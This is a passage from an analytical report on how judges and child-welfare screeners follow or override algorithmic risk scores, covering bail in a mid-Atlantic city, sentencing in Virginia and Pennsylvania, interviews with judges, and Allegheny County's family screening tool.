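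Release fell by 5.6 points among low-skill judges and didn't change among high-skill judges. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference by race is clearer. Release fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Most of the extra detentions were of people the tool had recommended releasing.

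The misconduct rate among released people hardly changed after these events, which suggests that the extra detentions prevented little misconduct. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of several percentage points.

### Whether predicting worse is deciding worse

Bail judges in this city could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A judge who detained people for other reasons was going beyond what the law allowed, so by the legal standard, a judge who predicted risk less accurately also made worse decisions. At sentencing, by contrast, a judge may have good reasons to depart from an accurate score. Virginia's judges, for example, were often lenient toward young defendants even though youth raised their scores.

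A judge who worries mainly about violence might accept many missed court dates, and would look unskilled on a measure that counts both equally. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and then weighting each offense by its estimated cost to society. The results were similar each time. With the cost weights, 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

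About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool among people with the same underlying risk. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so an effort to treat Black and white defendants more equally doesn't explain the others' errors. Most judges also did worse than the tool within each group of defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. These checks can't detect every private aim. For example, a judge who tried not to detain parents of small children would still look like a poor predictor.

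The 10 percent of judges who beat the tool are a reason to keep overrides, and researchers have also found overrides that improved on an algorithm in child protection. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single override policy would suit every judge. But it would be hard to give the power only to judges who use it well, because three and a half years of cases were not enough to grade most individual judges, and the obvious credentials didn't identify the good ones. Teaching judges seems more practical. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling them which of the people they released got into trouble, and advising them not to set money bail without looking at the defendant's finances.

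Better feedback would help less if judges were overriding the tool to protect themselves. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study of judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges cited risk scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify harsh conditions that eased other pressures on them, including heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Angelova's team reads the harsher decisions after a violent arrest as an overreaction to a vivid event. Judges could also have been harsher because they feared being blamed next, even if their view of the defendant's risk hadn't changed. Release rates recovered within four shifts, which fits either explanation.

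## Virginia: sentencing judges who followed the score in part

Sentencing judges may weigh aims besides risk, unlike the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Virginia was the first state to make a risk score a formal part of sentencing, and its records show how judges treat a score that covers only risk.

### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia's legislature abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85 percent of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To make room in the prisons, it told the new Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to find a way to divert 25 percent of the lowest-risk people convicted of drug and property crimes. The Commission finished its tool, the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, by 1996 and began a pilot in 1997, according to *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020), a study of how the state's judges use it. A revised version went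 statewide on July 1, 2002.

The tool applies to people convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud felony who have no past or present violent conviction and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes people who sold large amounts of cocaine and those whose offense carries a mandatory term.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the 2002 version of the score. The Commission derived the points from the records of 1,500 people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The score ranked people by how likely they were to be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. Its inputs were the type of offense, any additional offenses, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, past felony convictions and past incarceration as an adult. Being under 30 added 13 points,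 more than the 9 added for five or more past incarcerations. Later versions dropped employment and marital status.

To meet the legislature's target, the Commission set the cut-off to select the lowest-scoring 25 percent, then raised it by three points in July 2004. By fiscal year 2016, under a later version of the tool, 46 percent of people with a score counted as low risk.

A probation officer or prosecutor fills out the worksheets. The cover page shows the sentence range the guidelines recommend. Beneath it is a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the preparer checks if the score is below the cut-off. The score is on an inside page. For someone facing prison (more than 12 months), the alternative can be probation or a shorter term in a local jail. For someone facing jail, it is probation or another punishment without custody.

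The guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who sentences outside the range has to give a written reason. Disregarding the checked box doesn't count as sentencing outside the range. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts the judge as agreeing with the guidelines whether a recommended person gets the alternative or the ordinary term. So a Virginia judge can override the recommendation without giving a reason, while a Kentucky bail judge at least had to say "flight risk". The override also doesn't count against the judge's compliance record, which the legislature has considered since 2009 when deciding whether to reappoint judges.

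### Who got more time and who got less

Stevenson and Doleac matched the Commission's sentencing records to court records to add race and sex. They compared people just above the cut-off with people just below it, and eligible people with ineligible people before and after July 2002, much as Albright did in Kentucky.

At the cut-off, people who just missed the recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people who just got it, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. The gap was 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months (Stevenson and Doleac 2023, *Online Appendix*), but it could plausibly be anywhere from a few days to more than three months. The two groups were alike in age, race, criminal record and recommended sentence, so the people filling out the worksheets don't seem to have adjusted scores to move defendants across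 the cut-off.

The score also affected people far from the cut-off. Nobody had a score before 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac estimated one for each person from age, offense and criminal record. After Virginia adopted the tool, sentences rose by about 10 percent for the riskiest fifth of eligible people and fell by about 7 percent for the least risky fifth. Riskier people were already getting longer sentences, and the appendix figures imply that this relationship became 25 to 30 percent steeper.

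These changes canceled out. The appendix gives the tool's net effect on all eligible people:

| Outcome | Before the tool | Estimated change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | 79% | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | – | +4% | 0 to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19% | +0.8 point | −0.2 to +1.8 |

At best, the tool reduced incarceration by less than one percentage point. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported a small, statistically significant rise in new convictions, but in the published version (2024) they conclude only that the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

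The state designed the tool only to shorten sentences, and people above the cut-off were supposed to get the same sentences as before. But judges seem to have taken an unchecked box as a warning. If they had ignored it, the shorter sentences below the cut-off would have brought the average sentence down. The tool also had less room to reduce custody than the 25 percent target suggests, because judges were already keeping about 21 percent of eligible people out of jail and prison before it existed, even though the guidelines recommended custody for all of them.

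Virginia's separate score for sex offenses was designed to lengthen sentences, but it shortened them overall. It could only raise the top of the recommended range, by 50, 100 or 300 percent depending on the score. People just above the first cut-off got sentences about 34 percent longer than people just below it. But after the state adopted the score in 2001, the chance of incarceration for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points overall, and their sentences became about 24 percent shorter. The 2019 paper suggests that a low score protected judges from blame for leniency, and several judges told the researchers this. Albright proposed the same mechanism for bail, where it is just as hard to observe directly. Sex offenses also made up only 3 percent of cases, so the group is small.

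### The effect faded here too

The gap in sentences at the cut-off was widest in fiscal years 2003 and 2004, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk people who received an alternative fell more gradually, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by the 2010s. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges either paid attention to the tool while it was new and training sessions reminded them of it, or tried it and didn't find it useful.

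Virginia's judges drifted as Kentucky's elected judges did, even though Virginia's legislature appoints its judges, so judicial elections may not explain the drift. Elections could still have played some part in Virginia, because its chief prosecutors are elected and negotiate many of the sentences. The clearer similarity is that judges in both states could override the recommendation with almost no effort or consequences.

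### Young defendants

Judges gave an alternative to 44 percent of the people the tool recommended for one and to 16 percent of the people it didn't. Among people with the same score and recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older people to get an alternative. In an appendix comparison that also holds the judge constant, sentences were about 23 percent shorter for people under 23, about 12 percent shorter for women, and about 13 percent longer for Black defendants.

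Judges were probably lenient to young people because they considered a 20-year-old less blameworthy than a 35-year-old, as courts have long done, while knowing that young people reoffend more. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges could instead tell which young people were safer than their scores suggested. They built their own prediction model, which used more of the criminal record and the person's exact age. The judges' departures were unrelated to its predictions, and adding the model to the comparison left the gap for young people almost unchanged. The test can't rule out that judges saw things no record contains, such as a family willing to take someone in.

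Youth therefore affects the sentence twice, in opposite directions. Stevenson argues in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* that a judge could balance the two effects, but that a score with a hidden weight on age may prevent this. A judge who sees only an unchecked box may assume that the defendant has a bad record, when the 13 points for being under 30 made the difference. Virginia's points are public and a judge can turn to the inside page to see them, but few may do so. In a survey of the state's judges, only 29 percent called themselves "very familiar" with the tool, according to *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), an article by the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration.

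The judges' leniency reduced the tool's effect on young people but did not eliminate it. After 2002, the chance of incarceration for people under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older people, and their sentences lengthened by about 12 percent.

### Why reoffending did not fall

Moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people should prevent some crime, but judges' leniency toward young people limited this shift, since youth was one of the strongest predictors in the score. The score was also weak, with an AUC of 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stevenson and Doleac's own model, which had more data and included race, reached only 0.591, so a better formula would hardly have helped. They attribute the low figures to the similarity of the people the tool covers, who had all committed nonviolent felonies.

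The tool appears more accurate in the Commission's own check. In 2012, the Commission found that 12 percent of low-risk drug offenders were convicted of another felony within three years, compared with 44 percent of the higher-risk group. Given the sizes of the two groups, those rates imply an AUC of about 0.70. The two checks cover different years and perhaps different versions of the tool, and it isn't clear which better describes the tool judges used.

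Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether custody made higher-risk people more likely to reoffend, which would have offset the benefit of locking them up. They found that people just above the cut-off, who served more time, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. An effect that large is hard to believe, because the cut-off changed whether someone went to jail for only about 6 people in 100 and added less than two months to the average sentence. Some reduction is plausible, though, so diverting people near the cut-off probably led to some additional crime.

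### If judges had followed every recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the tool. In the 2019 version, everyone below the cut-off avoids custody, and everyone above it gets the sentence that a model predicts from the score and the guidelines recommendation alone. The table compares the results with what happened after 2002.

| Group compared | Measure | Actual change | Strict adherence |
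|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23, relative to older people | Chance of incarceration | +4 points | +15 points |
| Under 23, relative to older people | Sentence length | +12% | +45% |
| Black, relative to white | Chance of incarceration | No clear change | +3.7 points |
| Black, relative to white | Sentence length | No clear change | +8%, not significant |

The paper's introduction gives 53 percent instead of 45 for young people's sentences. The result for young people persisted under every definition of strict adherence the researchers used, but the racial result shrank and lost significance when strict adherence meant 6 or 12 months in jail, instead of no custody, for low-risk people facing prison.

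Black defendants would have fared worse because they were 11 percentage points less likely to be labeled low risk than white defendants with the same recommended sentence. That gap came mainly from differences in past incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. The simulated effect is still much smaller than the one for young people, because judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly without a score.

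Strict adherence would also have had a large benefit. According to the appendix, if every low-risk person had avoided custody, the share of eligible people sent to jail or prison would have fallen by 19 percentage points, and sentences would have been roughly 40 percent shorter. If the low-risk people facing prison had instead gone to jail for 12 months, those reductions would have been 7 points and 12 percent. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that the published article also found a small increase in reoffending, as one would expect with fewer people locked up.

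The harm to young people is relative, which the article's abstract obscures by listing "increased sentences for youth". People under 23 made up about 27 percent of those eligible. If incarceration had fallen by 19 percentage points overall and the gap between young and old had grown by 15, it would have fallen by about 23 points for older people and 8 for younger ones. Young people would then have gone to jail less often than before the tool. With the 12-month jail terms, the same arithmetic leaves young people slightly worse off than before. Both estimates are rough because the 15 points and the overall falls come from different versions of the simulation.

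Part of the harm to young people comes from the simulation's rule that equal scores must receive equal sentences. Virginia's tool made no recommendation for people above the cut-off, so a judge could be lenient with a high-scoring 20-year-old without contradicting it, but the simulation's rule prevented this.

Judges' discretion in Virginia corrected for the algorithm's age bias but worsened racial disparity, so *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to Pennsylvania's sentencing score, is only partly right to cite the state as a place where discretion corrected for an algorithm's bias. Judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to give an alternative sentence to a high-scoring Black defendant than to a similar white one. Among the half of judges whose sentences changed most at the cut-off, the tool's arrival also lengthened Black defendants' sentences by about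 17 percent relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac treat that finding as a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, since the judges who respond most to a score may differ in other ways.

*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses the same Virginia records to design advice that would stay fair no matter which parts of it judges followed. Its simulation assumes that judges would follow a new tool the way they followed the old one. The decline after 2004 makes this doubtful.

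### How often low-risk people got the alternative

Garrett and Monahan's figures for fiscal year 2016 show the tool in use long after the novelty had gone:

| Group | People | Received an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (recommended) | 3,396 | 42% |
| Higher risk (not recommended) | 4,020 | 23% |
| Eligible, no score on file | 1,027 | 40% |

Judges overrode the recommendation in 58 percent of the cases where the tool made one. The gap between defendants the tool recommended and those it did not was 19 percentage points, compared with 28 in Stevenson and Doleac's early data (44 and 16 percent). The tool and perhaps the definitions had changed in between, but a narrower gap is consistent with judges relying on the tool less.

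An "alternative" was often still a jail term. Among the low-risk people who received one, 86 percent got supervised probation, and 47 percent went to jail instead of prison. (A sentence could combine several sanctions.)

The share of low-risk people who got an alternative ranged from 22 to 67 percent among the state's 31 judicial circuits, and from 7 to 85 percent among individual judges. Much of the range among judges could be due to chance, because they averaged only about 21 low-risk cases each that year. Even if all 161 judges had identical habits, their rates could range from about 15 to 70 percent. Circuits averaged about 110 such cases, for which chance would produce a range of roughly 32 to 52 percent. The large differences between circuits therefore seem real.

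### What judges said

Garrett and Monahan also mailed a survey to all 161 circuit judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought the sentence for a drug or property crime should depend partly on the offender's risk of committing another crime, and a similar share said they were familiar with the tool. But about half always or almost always considered its result, and about a third relied mainly on their own experience. One judge paid the worksheets very little attention, adding, "I also don't go to psychics." Newly appointed judges received two slides of training on the tool.

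Six in ten judges thought colleagues would use alternatives more often if they had to explain in writing why they had refused one to a low-risk person. Two-thirds opposed such a rule, mostly because of the paperwork. Kentucky's experience suggests the six in ten may have been too hopeful about its effect, since a judge's reason can be as short as two words.

The judges complained most about the local alternatives to prison. Seven in ten rated alternatives such as outpatient drug or mental health programs as less than adequate, and three-quarters said having more of them would change their sentences. One judge reported a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health interview.

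### Do missing treatment places explain the overrides?

Garrett, Jakubow and Monahan tested this explanation in *Judicial Reliance on Risk Assessment in Sentencing Drug and Property Offenders* (2019). They found that the supply of mental health and drug treatment in Virginia's judicial districts correlated substantially with the use of alternatives to jail. This fits the survey and could explain why the circuits differed so much. The Commission also warns in its 2025 report that programs between probation and prison are not available everywhere.

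A correlation between districts can't show which came first, the programs or the judges' willingness to use them. Communities that prefer treatment to prison may both fund more programs and have judges who send people to them. Judges also have a reason to blame a shortage of programs, because that reflects better on them than indifference to the score.

In 2016, only 20 percent of the low-risk people who got an alternative were sent to drug treatment, and 1 percent to a drug court. Most alternatives needed only a probation officer or a bed in the local jail, so a shortage of treatment places did not rule most of them out. Scarcity could still matter, because a judge might refuse probation that came without treatment.

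Judges also gave alternatives to 941 higher-risk people while refusing them to 1,963 low-risk people. If places were limited, judges following the score could have offered those 941 places to low-risk people first, which would have covered almost half of the refusals. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because a defendant in one county can't use a place in another. Higher-risk people may also need treatment more. Sending an addicted person with a long record to treatment is sensible, but the legislature's aim was to reserve alternatives for the people least likely to reoffend.

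Treatment supply therefore probably explains some of the difference between places. It does much less to explain which defendants within a place got the alternative, or why judges responded to the score less after 2004. Supply could explain that decline only if local services had deteriorated, and none of these studies shows that they did.

### What else decided the sentence

In principle, a sentence can reflect both blame and risk. *Assessing Risk*, a short article by Garrett and Monahan for judges, describes the legal scholar Norval Morris's theory of "limiting retributivism," in which blame sets the upper limit of a punishment and the judge may consider risk below that limit. Virginia's use of risk scores roughly fits this theory, since the guidelines set the range and a low score allows a milder sentence. But if a judge thinks a young defendant deserves less punishment, the upper limit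 falls, and a high score can have little effect. A low score also has little effect where the county has no program that the judge trusts.

The lawyers negotiating a plea often weigh these factors instead of the judge. Roughly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and a plea agreement can fix the sentence in advance, subject to the judge's approval. In 2016, prosecutors prepared the paperwork in 83 percent of the cases with no score on file, compared with 53 percent of the others. Written plea agreements were also more common in the cases without scores, and people in those cases got alternatives almost as often as people with low scores. In fiscal year 2025, plea agreements were among the reasons judges cited most often for sentencing both below and above the guidelines.

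A change to the guidelines has also made the score less necessary. Since July 2021, a judge who finds that a defendant accepted responsibility, showed remorse or gave substantial help may order no custody and still be within the guidelines, if the recommended range starts at three years or less. Judges made that finding in 17.8 percent of all cases in fiscal year 2025. Under this rule, a judge can keep a remorseful 20-year-old with a high risk score out of custody without departing from the guidelines.

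## Pennsylvania's sentencing score and the reasons judges give

Sentencing judges in Virginia see a recommendation about the sentence and can turn the page to find the score behind it, but Pennsylvania judges see neither. At most, the state's tool shows them the note "Additional Information Recommended", and hardly any judges seem to act on it. Interviews with judges in Pennsylvania, and in several bail courts elsewhere, offer some explanations that court records can't.

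### Five drafts

In 2010, with Pennsylvania's prison population rising, the legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk score. Lawmakers hoped the score would identify people who could safely receive a punishment other than prison. The Commission published five drafts between April 2015 and July 2019. It approved a final version 7 to 2 in September 2019 (Associated Press, *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*, 2019), and courts began using it on July 1, 2020.

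According to *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss's interview study of the tool, the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, and they were overwhelmingly negative. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) groups the objections under procedural fairness, racial bias, gender discrimination and due process. The research group AI Now Institute (2019) and a law center at New York University commented on two drafts in 2018 and on the 2019 revision. County probation officers objected that they would have to write more reports with no more staff.

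The Commission responded by removing the disputed parts one at a time. Earlier drafts included a summary sheet that showed the judge the defendant's points, risk category and the reoffending rate at each score. They also included a separate scale for crimes against a person. Fewer than 5 percent of people went on to commit such a crime, so most of those the scale marked as dangerous would not have committed one. The Commission dropped the scale in 2019. It also dropped the summary sheet and all risk labels, after the state bar association voted unanimously against the tool but suggested that county probation offices could prepare reports on their own initiative, without the judge seeing a score.

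The cut-off for high risk also moved. Master's students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the tool at the Commission's request and found that 48 percent of the people it predicted would reoffend did not. They recommended raising the cut-off from 10 points to 12 if the Commission kept a high-risk group at all. The 48 percent is a little misleading because it describes the riskier half of the sample. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) lists 22,914 of 45,852 people in the "high" group. The draft would have labeled only about 16 percent of people high risk, and a smaller share of those labels would probably have been wrong.

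The Commission had set the high-risk cut-off at 10, one standard deviation (a measure of spread) above the average score, and argued that this rule avoided a political choice. But using one standard deviation instead of two is also a choice about how many people to flag. Despite defending 10, the Commission raised the cut-off to 12, which reduced the high-risk group to 4 percent.

### What the tool leaves on the form

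The score runs from 0 to 18 and estimates the risk of a new arrest within three years that leads to a conviction. It counts age, sex, the number and type of past convictions, the type of current offense, multiple current convictions, and any juvenile record. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age and one over 49 gets none. The Commission left out race. It also left out county, which many critics saw as a stand-in for race. It kept sex, which adds 1 point for men, because without it the share of women classed as low risk would have fallen from about 30 percent to 17 percent.

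The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* set three bands:

| Score | Category | Share of people | Note on the sentencing form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low risk | 18% | "Additional Information Recommended" |
| 5–11 | Typical risk | 78% | No recommendation |
| 12–18 | High risk | 4% | "Additional Information Recommended" |

Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, the form doesn't give the risk category, so the same note can mean that a defendant is unusually low risk or unusually high risk. By these shares, about four out of five people with the note are low risk. One judge Pruss interviewed thought colleagues might take the note as a warning because they know it comes from "the risk tool", but they would usually be wrong. A judge could often guess the category from the defendant's record. Still, removing the labels to protect high-risk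 defendants also meant that judges were no longer told who was low risk, and those were the defendants the legislature most wanted them to notice.

The additional information is usually a presentence investigation report, in which county probation staff describe the offense and the defendant's background. The tool therefore affects a sentence only if the judge sees the note, orders a report, learns something new from it and then chooses a different punishment. State rules require courts to use the tool to identify cases, but its recommendation is advisory, and a judge can override it by taking no action.

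In September 2026, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page still listed the tool, with no sign of repeal, and the law requiring it, the Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*, remained in force. The Commission has also revalidated the tool, as the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* requires every three years. Revalidation normally checks whether a score still predicts reoffending, not whether judges use it. The interviews about the tool's use come from its first three years.

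### Two judges out of fifteen

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, including Philadelphia and Allegheny, which contains Pittsburgh. She also interviewed three probation officers and four current or former members of the Commission's staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case where it had changed a decision about whether to order a report.

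Of the 86 judges Pruss approached, 17 percent took part. Some of those who agreed then referred her to colleagues. She thinks the sample leans toward judges who know more than most about risk scores, and some judges declined because they didn't know enough about the tool. This skew strengthens the main finding, because if the better-informed judges ignored the tool, the others probably did too.

The reason judges gave most often was that they found the score useless. They already had settled habits about ordering presentence reports, whether after every trial, only in serious cases, or almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half didn't find the reports helpful, because in many counties, including the two largest, they contain little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Several wanted other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending.

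Following the note could also hurt the defendant, because a report can take 60 days or longer and a low-risk defendant with a minor charge might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep someone locked up for eight more weeks on a computer program's advice. In such a case, overriding the recommendation better serves the legislature's purpose.

Many judges didn't know about the tool. Some asked Pruss to show them where the note appeared on the form. One didn't believe their county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The Commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but staff told Pruss that the pandemic had disrupted it. Judicial education may not have helped much anyway, since one judge was attending an online training session during the interview.

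Judges also objected to risk scores in general. About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Others raised racial bias or thought an experienced judge could do better. One said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot." Nine judges told Pruss that judges dislike taking instructions, though none thought this was true of themselves.

Pruss attributes the result to the organization of the courts, which made the tool easy to ignore, rather than to distrust of algorithms. In her account, county habits had already settled the decision that the tool was meant to influence, years of public pressure had led the Commission to remove most of the tool's content, and the courts had no reliable way of telling judges about it. She notes that distrust tended to come up later in the interviews, when she asked about other concerns, but this is weak evidence because her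 questions about risk scores in general came last. Stronger evidence is that only one of the four judges who were outspoken supporters of other risk tools regularly consulted this one. Some preferred a longer assessment that their county's probation staff already included in presentence reports. Distrust also can't explain why judges who didn't know the note existed didn't use it.

The Commission's early analysis, from 2021, supports the judges' accounts. It found no change in how often judges ordered presentence reports after the tool was introduced. The total could have stayed the same if judges ordered more reports for flagged defendants and fewer for everyone else. Something similar happened in Dane County, where the PSA changed individual bail decisions without changing the number of releases. But in Pennsylvania that would require judges to read the note, and most of those Pruss interviewed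 did not.

Pruss concludes that risk scores use up scarce resources and have shown no benefits, and that states should abandon them. Pennsylvania's experience supports the claim about resources and benefits, since the Commission spent nearly a decade on a tool with no measurable effect. It is less informative about stronger designs. When Kentucky attached a recommendation directly to the bail decision, judges' behavior changed at once, though the change didn't last. Some opponents of Pennsylvania's tool saw its weakness as a partial victory. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organizer who had campaigned against it, called the approved version "considerably less damaging" than the earlier ones.

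### What bail judges say

Pretrial scores are harder to overlook, because a court officer often presents them at the hearing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* draws on sociologist Sino Esthappan's interviews in 2022 and 2023 with 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44 percent of the judges then hearing bail cases there. Most found the scores useful even when they doubted them, and they decided case by case how much weight to give them.

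The charge mattered most. One judge's rule was to follow the score for defendants the judge would release on a promise anyway, and to be ready to disregard it for others. Another, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, disliked that the score rated a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack high risk because of an old record. She also thought the score did not account for the danger of guns with extended magazines. Esthappan later watched her decide six cases in half an hour from a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant had a low score and a charge involving such a magazine. Garcia interrupted the defense lawyer and ordered detention.

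Judges who used the PSA told other researchers much the same. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with judges in three cities that had adopted the tool early. They described overriding the score when a defendant was mentally ill or faced a weapons charge. In domestic violence cases they wanted more than the score, such as the victim's statement and any history of abuse. Some overrides favored the defendant. One judge, for example, was inclined to release people repeatedly arrested for public nuisance offenses, although their missed court dates gave them very high scores.

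The title of that study refers to a theory by three legal scholars, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, that judges begin with a hunch, which careful thought can then correct. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could prompt the correction, but they use the theory to interpret the interviews and don't test it. The judges' accounts seem less hopeful. Those who liked the PSA most tended to see it as confirming what they had already decided, and as most useful to younger colleagues. For the score to prompt a correction, a judge has to treat disagreement with it as a reason to think again, but these judges could explain the disagreement by pointing to something the score left out.

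Explaining the score more fully might not help, at least in the form one team tried. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight judges who already used the PSA to think aloud while deciding invented cases. After each decision, the researchers showed which single change in the defendant's record, such as one fewer missed court date, would have changed the recommendation. They hoped this would help judges notice when a recommendation depended on a detail. All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them, and more training for the last four made no difference. One judge said that a big jump in the recommendation after a small change would make them doubt the tool.

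The same judges gave mixed accounts of the PSA. One never looked at the recommendations in court and thought the tool was invalid for domestic violence. Another trusted it at the extremes, a 1 or a 6, and examined the individual facts for scores in between. A third followed it when it was close to their own view, for consistency. One thought a score of 2 was a mistake for a young man with no record, apparently not realizing that the tool adds points for being under 23.

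Another judge said the court was using the PSA in something like a pilot program, and the training had asked judges to go along with the recommendations so that researchers could assess them. The judge often did so, even when the conditions seemed a lot to ask of the defendant. The tool's developer has said that judges are free to depart from the recommendations. One judge's recollection can't show how common such requests are, but in a court that made one, agreement between decisions and recommendations could reflect the trainers' wishes as much as the judges' opinions of the score.

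Judges in Esthappan's study also talked about blame. One said the worst nightmare was releasing someone on a low bond who then hurts somebody. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might appear in it the next day. A judge admitted to sometimes citing the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. Albright proposed that similar protection from blame explained Kentucky's releases. But Esthappan found that judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score, so the score protected them when they followed it and released someone, but didn't stop them from ignoring it to detain someone.

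### Comparing the reasons with the records

Interviews show which reasons judges are willing to give, but not how often they follow a score, and judges may not know how much it influences them. In Dane County, showing the PSA to the judge raised agreement by almost 6 percentage points. A judge there could still honestly say that the printout only confirmed decisions already made.

Surveys have a similar problem. In a national survey by DeMichele's team, cited by Esthappan, 79 percent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. The Dane County judge could have said the same, but that judge's decisions matched the recommendations nearly as often when the judge hadn't seen the PSA.

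The reason judges give most often, the seriousness of the charge, matches the records. Kleinberg's team found that New York City's judges gave the charge too much weight. That looks like an error if the aim is to prevent missed court dates, but less so if the judge is worried about a shooting. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the less accurate judges would have done better by giving violent charges more weight.

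The evidence only partly supports judges' claims that they defer to the score in easy cases. In Kentucky, judges' decisions tracked the score among people with few points but not in the middle of the scale. But judges in the mid-Atlantic city released more than half of the people with the highest score, and Kentucky's judges kept setting money bail for many people with minor charges and low scores until the state made release automatic in such cases.

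The belief that scores are mainly for inexperienced judges has the least support. Few judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the tool, and experience didn't predict which ones would. One judge interviewed by DeMichele and colleagues guessed that judges were right 50 percent of the time, the tool 60 percent, and the two together 80 percent. In the Dane County trial, combining the two led to no clear improvement.

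Fear of a bad release appears in both kinds of evidence. The mid-Atlantic city's judges became stricter for a few shifts after police arrested a released defendant for a serious violent felony, as one would expect from the nightmare that Esthappan's judge described. In the records, nearly all of the extra strictness fell on non-white defendants, a pattern that judges are less likely to bring up themselves.

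## Allegheny County: call screeners, supervisors and wrong scores

Allegheny County introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. Pennsylvania's judges can easily overlook their sentencing tool, but the county's child-welfare staff have to generate an AFST risk score before they finish a report. For the highest and lowest scores, the software also fills in a decision, which stands unless a supervisor changes it. According to the county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the tool should "support, not replace" the judgment of its staff.

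### One report, from the call to the decision

In an invented example, a school nurse calls the hotline about a nine-year-old boy who often arrives hungry. He has told her that his mother's boyfriend drinks heavily. The call screener takes down the details and learns that the boy lives with his mother, his five-year-old sister and the boyfriend.

Pennsylvania law divides such reports into two types. The county must investigate reports of abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. It may investigate or close reports of a general risk of harm, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The tool is only for this second type. In 2017, 21 percent of reports were of the first type, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). If the boy had said that the boyfriend beat him, the county would have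 had to investigate, whatever the family's score.

The nurse's report is discretionary, so the screener checks everyone's name against the county's data warehouse, which combines records from 21 sources, including child protection, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and the county jail. Suppose the search shows two earlier reports about the mother and a jail booking for the boyfriend. The screener adds the whole household to the file and clicks to generate the score. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018).

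For each child, the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. It converts the estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and gives the whole report the highest score among the children. The first version, which the county replaced in November 2018, also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and it displayed the higher of the two predictions. In an example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, the younger scored 7 and 11, and the screener saw 15. The county dropped the prediction of new reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

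In April 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described two sets of rules, which it calls protocols:

- **High-risk protocol:** the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is younger than 16. The software selects "screen in".
- **Low-risk protocol:** the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7. The software selects "screen out".

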